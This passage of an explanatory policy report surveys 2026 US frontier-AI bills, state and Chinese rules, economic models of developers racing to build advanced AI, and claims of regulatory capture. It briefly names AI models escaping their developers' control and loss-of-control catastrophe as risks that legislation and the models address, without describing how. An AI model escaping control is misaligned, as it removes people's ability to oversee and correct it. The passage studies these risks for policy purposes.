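In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, which is more modest than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA can ground an airline itself, but under the draft only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend it. The draft requires the same scale of harm as the FRONTIER Act but covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones points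 out that this leaves out fraud.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The policy framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models if its yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

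Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. One difference is the need to convince a judge first. A judge could protect a company from a repeat of what happened in June, but might take too long to rule on a model that was already causing damage.

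Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. thezvi's post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would revise the clauses overriding state law so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. thezvi thinks the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said should come before any override of state law.

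Senate negotiators were working on a third version. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this version would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Other bills would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents.

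The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is at the other end of the range. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No official can refuse a release under it.

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Democrats had won both houses in the November elections, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

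### What the states and China already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to get approval before release. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish and follow a safety plan. New York's RAISE Act uses a similar revenue threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that all three are among the laws the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, was meant to displace.

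China has had a working permission system since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is legally a filing, but in practice a company can't launch the service until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts it. Research not offered to the public is exempt, so the system regulates releases but not training.

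Official guidance from 2024 is one example of a written standard. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse. But the first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values". Much of the test therefore protects the government from criticism, and a high score is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

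China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so requiring advance permission evidently need not reduce a market to a handful of firms. However, that total includes many services that pose little risk of catastrophe, and it leaves out companies that gave up or never applied. China's experience shows that officials can process hundreds of applications against a written test, but not that they could judge the safety of the few most capable models.

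### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What needs permission | Threshold | Small developers | Who pays | Who can stop a model | Cap on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developing advanced or high-risk models | Models such as GPT-4, or high-risk use | Not addressed | Not stated | Independent oversight body | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Release, which depends on federal testing | 10²⁶ operations | No known exemption | Not stated | Energy Department, if a developer refuses testing | No |
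| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Classified level of hacking ability | Not addressed | Not stated | Nobody, under the order itself | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing, but large developers must register | 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Exempt from registration and audits | Developers | Secretary of Commerce | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing | Very large models, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Exempt | Developers | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No |
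| California's law | Nothing | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million revenue for most duties | Fewer duties | Developers | Nobody | No |
| China's registration | Launching a public service | Power to shape opinion or mobilise people | No exemption by size | Developers pay for their own tests | Cyberspace Administration | No |

American proposals have moved away from licences since 2023. Only the 2023 framework would have made developers wait for official approval. The later bills rely mostly on disclosure, outside checks and emergency powers.

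### Excess entry or outside harm

None of these proposals treats the number of developers as the problem. If two companies each spent $5 billion to train nearly identical models and then split the same customers, much of the second $5 billion would be waste under the excess entry theorems, but none of the bills would give officials a reason to object.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of property excludes any loss in the value of equity, so if an entrant wiped out the value of its rivals' shares, the loss would not count as property damage under the act. The bill also orders a yearly report on barriers to entry for verification organisations, because its sponsors want more of these organisations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists a serious erosion of competition among the "adverse AI incidents" that testing should look for, so its sponsors were worried about too few competitors.

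All the American proposals are meant to prevent harm to outsiders, while China's system is largely about political control. If supporters of the American proposals are right about the harm, the case for acting doesn't depend on whether the market has too many developers. But the excess-entry theorems can't be used to support these proposals.

Business stealing does affect one part of the FRONTIER Act, the requirement that verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a new model has an expected harm of 20 and would bring its users benefits worth 100, of which they could get 95 from models already on sale. If the verifier counts all 100, the model passes, even though society gains only 5 from it. The bill doesn't specify whether to count total or added benefits, but the regulations could require verifiers to count only added benefits.

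### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying safety duties to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year, instead of to models above a computing threshold.

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of risk and is getting worse. Developers now gain much of a model's ability from methods applied after the main training run, or by letting it work longer on each question. They can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company might use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then 5 × 10²⁵ to train a small one on its output. The small model might be nearly as capable, but it would not count as a frontier model because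 its training used only half the threshold amount.

Some risks also arise from a company's behaviour, whichever model it uses. Weak security can let a thief take any of its models, and a company may cause harm by using several models together internally. Spending is simple to audit, and a start-up would know that the rules did not apply to it. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies.

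A trigger based on a developer's spending could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, especially by copying from a larger one. One reply is that the most capable models are likely to come first from the biggest spenders, so their conduct matters most. This is reasonable for new dangers but less convincing for a danger that persists as the cost of reproducing it falls from $1 billion to $10 million. A law could use both triggers, and the FRONTIER Act partly does, since an emergency order can apply to a frontier developer of any size and to later models trained on a suspended model's output.

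Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold. A research company funded by investors and with no sales could therefore spend $9 billion in three years without having to publish a safety plan or register. Anthropic's framework would cover this company because passing either threshold is enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would also cover it.

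### Objections and replies

In the United States, the main constitutional objection is that requiring permission to publish a model may be a prior restraint on speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument against export licences for encryption source code, but it later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case. Defenders of licensing can reply that people read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers. Courts might also uphold a rule about a model's capabilities even if they would strike down one about what it may say. They have not settled the question, but a licence covering a company's security practices would probably be easier to defend than a licence to publish.

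Ball objects on practical grounds that nobody yet knows what a safe model looks like. He argues that developers learn how to design safeguards from large numbers of real users, which they can't do if the government keeps the model from the public. He also doubts that officials have the expertise to write a standard, and reports that the administration fired an experienced new head of its AI testing centre within days.

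A gradual release could address part of this, since a few thousand users would expose many faults before millions had access. It would not work for a model whose developer publishes the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Private verifiers could supply some of the missing expertise, but officials would still have to judge whether the verifiers were any good. The FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days to write minimum requirements and require it to review them every year. That schedule is ambitious if Ball is right about the staff.

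Delay also costs developers money. According to Ball, they earn back a large part of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 120 days, Anthropic's 19-day suspension took up about 16% of it. A 30-day review would take up a quarter, and the 90 days in the original draft of the executive order would have taken up three-quarters.

But these figures are for a case in which only one company has to wait. If every developer faced the same 30-day review, competitors' models would also arrive 30 days later, and the profitable period would mostly start later rather than get shorter. A company can also prepare for release during the review. Delay does the most damage when it falls on one company without warning, as it did in June, which is a better argument for publishing a timetable than for having no review.

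Critics on the other side object that the bills would let the government act only in extreme cases. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve no actual harm, so the government would hear about many problems it had no power to stop. Applying the $1 billion threshold to each incident separately is a particular weakness, because a model could steal $2 billion in 500 thefts of $4 million each without any theft coming near the threshold.

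Supporters of a high threshold can answer that ordinary criminal and consumer law already covers theft, and that a power to shut down a company's main product should be hard to use. That is a fair answer for frauds that victims notice and police can trace. But a high threshold also means the emergency power would rarely replace the everyday supervision a safety licence provides.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let developers build today's most dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, those models would fall outside the act until Congress changed it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a broader or narrower definition, but Biometric Update reports that it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Both limits stop officials from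 extending their own powers to small firms, but the rules would keep up with the technology only if Congress acted quickly.

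## Models of AI competition: whether limiting entry would reduce risk

None of the bills treats the number of frontier AI developers as a problem, but the number could affect safety if competition makes each developer less careful. Several economists published models of this in 2026, and in most of them rivalry can make AI development faster and more dangerous. A government could respond by capping entry, or by imposing a conduct rule without limiting the number of developers.

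A cap on entry is more likely to work here than in the example of the polluted river, where even a sole chemical plant would have borne none of the damage. In most of these models, a catastrophe also ruins the developers, so a developer that creates more of the total danger has more reason to reduce it. That assumption is reasonable for a loss of control over AI, but less so for a fraud or a terrorist attack that leaves the developer in business.

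### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of finishing first, while safety work lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but takes the firm longer to build it.

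In some models of AI competition, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of the pool to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. On this reasoning, two firms with 50,000 chips each would together use more chips for safety than four firms with 25,000 each.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect to lose from building AGI. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. The winner can expect to lose 25, but a firm that stays out while another wins can expect to lose 75. Each firm therefore prefers to race, although all would be better off if none did. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, this may help explain why some executives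 warn about AI while spending billions on it.

In this model, a government that restricts chips or other resources, leaving each firm with less, always delays AGI. The restriction also makes AGI safer once it arrives if the number of firms is above the critical number, but more dangerous if it is below.

Impatience is one possible reason for the reversal. A firm that expects to profit from AGI wants the profit soon. When resources are plentiful, AGI is already close, so the firm loses little by taking slightly more care. A shortage delays the profit and makes it more tempting to rush. A firm that expects to lose from AGI would rather delay it, but plentiful resources weaken that restraint because AGI will arrive soon whatever the firm does.

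Dziuda therefore suggests that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. This is the most direct argument for an entry cap in any of these models. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, as can binding commitments to go slower and a cautious public project that competes with private firms.

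The model's prediction for a cap also holds only if the remaining firms take over the excluded firms' resources. The chips and researchers might instead go to another industry or country.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a later decision, when two firms that have each built a system must choose when to release it. They use "entry" to mean release in the first of two periods, so their results concern timing and do not directly show how many firms a government should allow.

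If a firm releases its system without waiting, it finds out whether the system is safe and withdraws it after one period if it isn't. A firm that waits can test its system privately, though the test may miss a danger, and can watch what happens to its rival. The firm that releases early keeps more than half the market if both end up selling safe systems.

This example uses their formulas and assumes a 20% chance that the technology is unsafe. The two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A firm with the market to itself earns 100 a period from a safe system and pays 500 in liability for an unsafe one. Firms that release together split both amounts. The table compares two cases. In the first, the early firm keeps 80% of the market and tests catch every unsafe system. In the second, it keeps 55% and tests miss 15% of unsafe systems.

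| | Large head start, perfect test | Small head start, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 30 each | 30 each |
| Both wait and test | 40 each | 26 each |
| One releases now, the other waits | 44 and 16 | 24 and 36 |
| What would earn them most together | Both waiting | At least one releasing now |
| What they do | Both release now | Both wait |

With a large head start and a perfect test, the firms should wait, because they could learn everything from testing that they would learn from a risky release. But each gains by releasing while the other waits, so both release and earn 30 instead of 40. If the early firm kept between 62.5% and 75% of the market, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute this version of the race to fear of missing out.

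When the head start from releasing first is small and the safety test is imperfect, an early release provides information that testing might miss. Each firm would rather let its rival take the risk of releasing first, because it can then learn from the rival's experience whether its own system is safe. Both therefore wait, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

Premature release is more likely when the head start is larger or the two systems are more alike. Similar systems are more likely to both prove safe, and if they do, the firms will compete later, which makes a head start valuable. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem changes from premature release to too little entry, and then disappears because the firms would not release early even if they cooperated.

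"Insufficient" here means too little to maximize the firms' combined profit. Society may still be better off if they wait. In the example with the imperfect test, if buyers gain as much from a safe system as the firms earn, early release is better for society only when an unsafe system does less than about 1,100 of total harm. If the harm is greater, society benefits from the firms' reluctance to go first. Choi and colleagues likewise find that delay is usually best for society when the possible harm is large.

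A sole firm would wait and test in both versions of the example, so a cap of one firm would prevent premature release. It would also reduce the chance that an unsafe system passes testing from almost 28% with two firms to 15% with one, because with two firms either test might miss the danger.

But if a conduct rule made the two firms share their test results, an unsafe system would get through only when both tests missed it. If the tests are independent, as the model assumes, that happens about 2% of the time, so in this example two firms that share results are safer than one.

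Choi and colleagues do not recommend limiting the number of firms. They suggest setting liability at the right level, reducing first-mover advantages and encouraging more varied technology. Because governments may have few ways to do the last two, they also see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act.

### A common limit on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effect of the number of developers with that of a conduct rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses what share to use for making its systems more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

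A slower developer has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of its current systems. With Gan's central figures, the extra knowledge matters more, so going slower reduces total risk. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them.

Suppose one of three developers is considering a one-month delay. Postponing its earnings would cost it 0.25% of their value, and the lower chance of winning the commercial prize would cost it another 2.5%. The second cost comes from business stealing, since any chance the developer loses goes to its rivals. Because the developer accounts for a third of the danger, delaying alone would reduce the total only a third as much as if all three delayed. It will therefore delay only if a delay by all three would reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of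 catastrophe, added up over the period) by at least 8.3 percentage points, three times the combined cost of 2.75%.

A common rule slows all three together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. The month is then worthwhile even if it reduces cumulative hazard by as little as 0.25 points.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
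| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing, each spending 25% on safety | 75% | 15.8 months | 54% |
| Three under a common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this calibration, removing one of three developers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while the common rule cuts it to about 6% without removing any developer.

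These results assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. Gan also considers the case in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Additional competitors then don't always make each developer race harder, because each has less chance of winning the prize in a crowded market. Each would choose the same speed with five developers as with two. In the cases he calculates, the total risk still rises as the number of developers increases from one to five. His published figures imply a risk of 51% to 60% with two developers and 83% to 90% with five.

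### How much the calibration can support

The percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures were judgements. He also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose how strongly a head start affects the prize to match that assumption.

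The estimated risk depends heavily on how much a head start is assumed to matter. If it mattered half as much, the risk with three developers would be 49%, lower than the 53% with two developers in the main calibration. If it mattered twice as much, the risk with three developers would be 81%. Nobody has measured how much a head start matters, so the effect of removing one developer is very uncertain.

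A common rule still greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe when the danger is assumed to be much lower. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, racing developers reach that full risk, while the rule lowers it to about 4%. But surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, developers in the model would race faster than Gan assumes even if a head start did not affect the prize, so his main calibration no longer works.

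The direction of some results also depends on how safety research works. If time alone did not improve safety knowledge, going slower would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing developers would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

### An entry cap compared with a conduct rule

When the total danger doesn't depend on the number of developers, capping that number reduces risk only by slowing developers down. With a cap of two, developers would choose an 11% research share, and the risk would fall to 53%. A rule holding three developers to the same share would reduce the risk equally and keep the third in the market for customers who prefer its products. The government could also tighten the rule further.

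When each developer adds its own danger, a cap can lower risk by reducing the number of developers, which a speed rule can't do. With three developers following the common rule, the risk is about 6%. Removing one of them while keeping the same research share would lower it to about 4%, a much smaller gain than the one from the rule itself.

In Gan's model, a cap of one developer would be as effective as the common rule, because a sole developer has no rival to race and takes all of the danger into account. The formulas give a risk of about 6% under the first assumption and 4% under the second. But Gan's calculation leaves out consumers, so it does not count the higher prices and reduced choice that a monopoly would bring.

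Much of the conduct rule's advantage in this comparison depends on a long delay. A developer that spent only 0.06% of its computing power on capability research would have almost stopped that research, and the takeoff period would last nearly six years. If the rule can cause no more than 12 months of delay, the risk is 47%. With two racing developers, the risk is 53% and the takeoff period is almost 10 months longer than with three. A government that can accept only a short delay therefore gains much less by choosing a rule over a cap.

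Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research would reduce the risk to 54%, about the same reduction as removing one competitor. The three developers would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. Adding a common speed limit to this requirement would reduce the risk to 4%. For this reason, Gan expects the race to continue under the White House accord, which sets no speed limit.

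### Whether developers could slow down by themselves

A government might need neither a cap nor a rule if one developer's restraint persuaded the others to follow. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one developer convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three developers in his model adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as under the common rule.

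Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can hold back without any law, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint is possible. Faster progress on safety and greater patience make restraint more likely. The firms respond only to the profits they might lose, so a danger that falls entirely on outsiders would give them no reason to slow down.

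Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its latest system until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress openness about systems that firms use internally. Requiring firms to disclose these systems would be a conduct rule and would not reduce the number of firms.

An enforced speed limit has a similar weakness, because a developer that secretly breaks it improves its chance of winning. Inspectors would need to know how each company uses its computers. A cap on the number of companies is easier to check, since a regulator can count them, but it leaves those companies free to race. If developers set a speed limit themselves, they might break competition law. Gan argues that the law should treat agreements about research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices, but accepts that an exemption could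 do harm.

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its discoveries immediately. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would move the whole industry forward, so they would all slow to the pace the common rule would set. This is an ideal case, because in practice companies would keep some research private and publish the rest late, and foreign competitors could also read what they published.

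### What the models leave out

Foreign developers could undo much of the benefit of a national policy. Suppose there are three developers in one country and an equally capable one abroad. Limiting the country to two would leave three in the race, so in Gan's main calibration the risk would fall only from 81% to 75%. A domestic speed limit would have the same problem, because the foreign developer could keep racing.

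*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the same concern about competition between the United States and China. It cites the closure of safety teams at major AI companies as evidence that both sides are keeping safety work to a minimum. The closures are weak evidence about the effect of foreign rivals, since domestic competition or internal disputes might have caused them.

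Choi and colleagues also leave out leaked and openly released models. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, but a firm can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded or stolen. The harm can then continue after everyone knows about it, which makes early release a much worse way to learn whether a system is safe. An entry cap would give thieves fewer companies to steal from, but a single theft could still give a dangerous model to people who never held a licence.

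The models also assume that all developers are equally careful. A cap on entry that kept out the most careful developer could increase the danger. A rule that applied to every developer would not require the government to guess which one is most careful.

Concentration creates risks of its own. Choi and colleagues point out that if banks, hospitals and other critical services rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many services at once, but their formal model leaves this out. A cap might increase this dependence. It would also leave fewer people in control of very capable systems, and none of the calculations above includes the risk that they abuse that control.

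Finally, the governments in these calculations choose the policy that works best, without pressure from the companies. In practice, a cap would create a rent for the developers inside it, who would then have reason to lobby over the number of licences. A speed limit can also favour established developers, because a company that starts behind will struggle to catch up if the limit binds it as tightly as its rivals.

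## Whether AI licensing would protect the leading companies

None of the American proposals caps the number of AI developers, so a licence could protect the leading companies only indirectly. It might cost more than a newcomer can pay, delay a rival's release, or set conditions that some kinds of developer can't meet. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy in Trump's White House, thinks the leading companies want this protection.

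In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that the two companies already had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without an exemption from competition law, an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators with ties to Anthropic to police weaker competitors. If they made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down, he wrote, that would reveal a bid for capture.

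In a column for Townhall, the commentator Erick Erickson argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily and a start-up can't. Liability, he says, grows with what a product does, so it would cost a large company more. He notes that Amodei asks Congress for audits in his essay but doesn't mention product liability there. Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column, and the column gives the wrong day for Sacks's post. Its factual claims need checking, but the argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on them.

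The two critics' arguments are not entirely consistent. If Anthropic and OpenAI are alone at the frontier and pulling further ahead, as Sacks reports them claiming, they have little reason to fear start-ups. The accusation makes more sense if the companies are thinking about later rivals. Erickson singles out Meta, whose open models he estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones. A rule that slowed such rivals could be worth far more to the leaders than it cost them.

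### What it would take to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people find capture almost everywhere because they accept weak evidence of it. Regulation nearly always makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Stigler encouraged this habit by proposing that researchers deduce the purpose of a law from its effects.

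They instead set three requirements for anyone alleging capture. The accuser should first define the public interest in a way that evidence could prove wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive isn't sufficient.

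Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for showing capture, and they admit that their approach may miss some real cases. Erickson's first example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old airline regulator. Carpenter and Moss agree that this American case comes closest to meeting their requirements, but even there they find proof that the airlines caused the policy elusive.

Suppose an AI rule costs developers $200 million a year and deprives customers of competition worth another $300 million. The rule could be considered in the public interest if it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than half a percentage point. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows what the two sides disagree about. Sacks accepts that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries, but says no evidence supports the level of alarm.

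The second requirement is harder for the critics to meet because Congress has passed no licensing law, which leaves only proposals to examine. Those proposals have moved away from licensing since 2023, so any companies that have been pushing for a barrier have been failing to get one.

The leading AI companies may instead have been pushing for weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets rules weakened at the public's expense, and they think most of the recent complaints about capture concern this kind. One of their examples is federal banking regulators overriding state mortgage laws in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In the closing chapter of their book, they say the older picture of incumbents buying entry barriers is increasingly hard to reconcile with the world.

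New York's RAISE Act fits the corrosive pattern better than any AI bill fits the older one. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors campaigned against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The industry clearly acted and the policy clearly changed, but it is less clear that the ban would have served the public, or that Hochul would have kept it without the lobbying, since she also wanted New York's law to match California's.

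Even if capture were proven, the right response would depend on how strong it was. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and "weak" if the rule still does more good than harm. In the example above, suppose lobbying adds $100 million of pointless paperwork to a rule that prevents $800 million of expected harm. The rule's net benefit falls from $300 million to $200 million, so Congress should remove the paperwork and keep the rule.

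### Why a company's support proves little

A company may support a rule because the rule shuts rivals out, or because, like the developers in the race models, it wants to be more careful but would risk falling behind if it did so alone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote one of those models, told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

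Companies also have more mundane motives. The legal scholar Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, says companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government intervention. They may also want an official stamp that reassures customers. The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan essay, uses the meatpackers as a precedent for AI capture, but its account also contains a good way to probe a company's motives, since the packers' main objection when Congress strengthened inspection in 1906 was to paying for it.

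Details of this kind are more informative than general support, because the two main motives imply different preferences.

| Feature of the rule | A company that wants rivals shut out would prefer | A company that wants a common constraint would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One that catches smaller rivals as they grow | One that covers everyone at the frontier and exempts newcomers |
| Fee | The same amount for every developer | An amount that rises with revenue or computing |
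| Liability | Protection from lawsuits once a model is approved | Liability alongside the rule |
| Existing models | An exemption for models already on sale | The same duties for old and new models |
| Speed | Faster approval for companies with a record | A limit that binds the leader most |

Anthropic does fairly well on the first row. The revenue and spending thresholds in its framework exempt nearly every start-up. Erickson worries that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not, but a start-up below the threshold would not need a licence. The exemption is weaker evidence about larger rivals such as Meta, which the rule would cover, and it may also be necessary to get any bill through Congress.

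Erickson reads Amodei's silence on liability as a sign of self-interest. The silence is weak evidence, because an essay can leave something out for many reasons, and a company that wanted a constraint on all companies might still dislike lawsuits. If Anthropic lobbied for immunity in return for passing an audit, that would be stronger evidence of self-interest.

Liability also can't do everything an audit does. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a company can't pay damages beyond its assets, so it has too little reason to prevent harm larger than that. A start-up with $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage pays only 1% of it. Liability bears more heavily on rich companies, as Erickson argues, partly because poor ones can't pay in full. Trout proposes making the major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer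 that they own together. A newcomer would then pay a premium that its rivals helped set. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in such a rule.

### What companies have said and spent

In the best-known study of capture in AI policy, from 2024, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence the rules. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described open lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. These fears are closer to corrosive capture than to Sacks's accusation. However, the findings are informed opinions, and the interviews took place before any of the current bills existed.

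Later legal scholarship describes subtler ways for companies to influence regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology firms promote their own internal practices as industry standards, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or differently designed products will struggle to comply. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies can use safety evaluations and audits to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Both arguments are plausible, but neither work measures how often companies do these things.

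Companies may have the most influence after a law passes, when an agency fills in the details. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, cites 2006 research by Jason and Susan Yackee on about 40 federal rules. They found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction business commenters wanted, while other commenters had little effect. Most of those rules attracted far less attention than frontier AI does.

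Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to their disclosures. Anthropic's spending has since risen. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on and don't show which side it took.

Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025, raised about $125 million that year, including large sums from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework in place of state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

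By early 2026, industry funding for opposition to strict state rules was more than nine times Anthropic's contribution. That is hard to explain if most large developers thought strict rules would protect them from competition. Anthropic's spending is consistent with seeking such protection or with supporting the rules for other reasons.

OpenAI's record is the hardest to interpret. In 2022 it told European officials that the EU's AI Act should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. The next year Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In September 2026 the company called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News, while its president was a major donor to Leading the Future. A company that supports regulation in general but opposes specific rules could be trying to weaken them, or its staff may disagree with each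 other.

### Who backed which proposal

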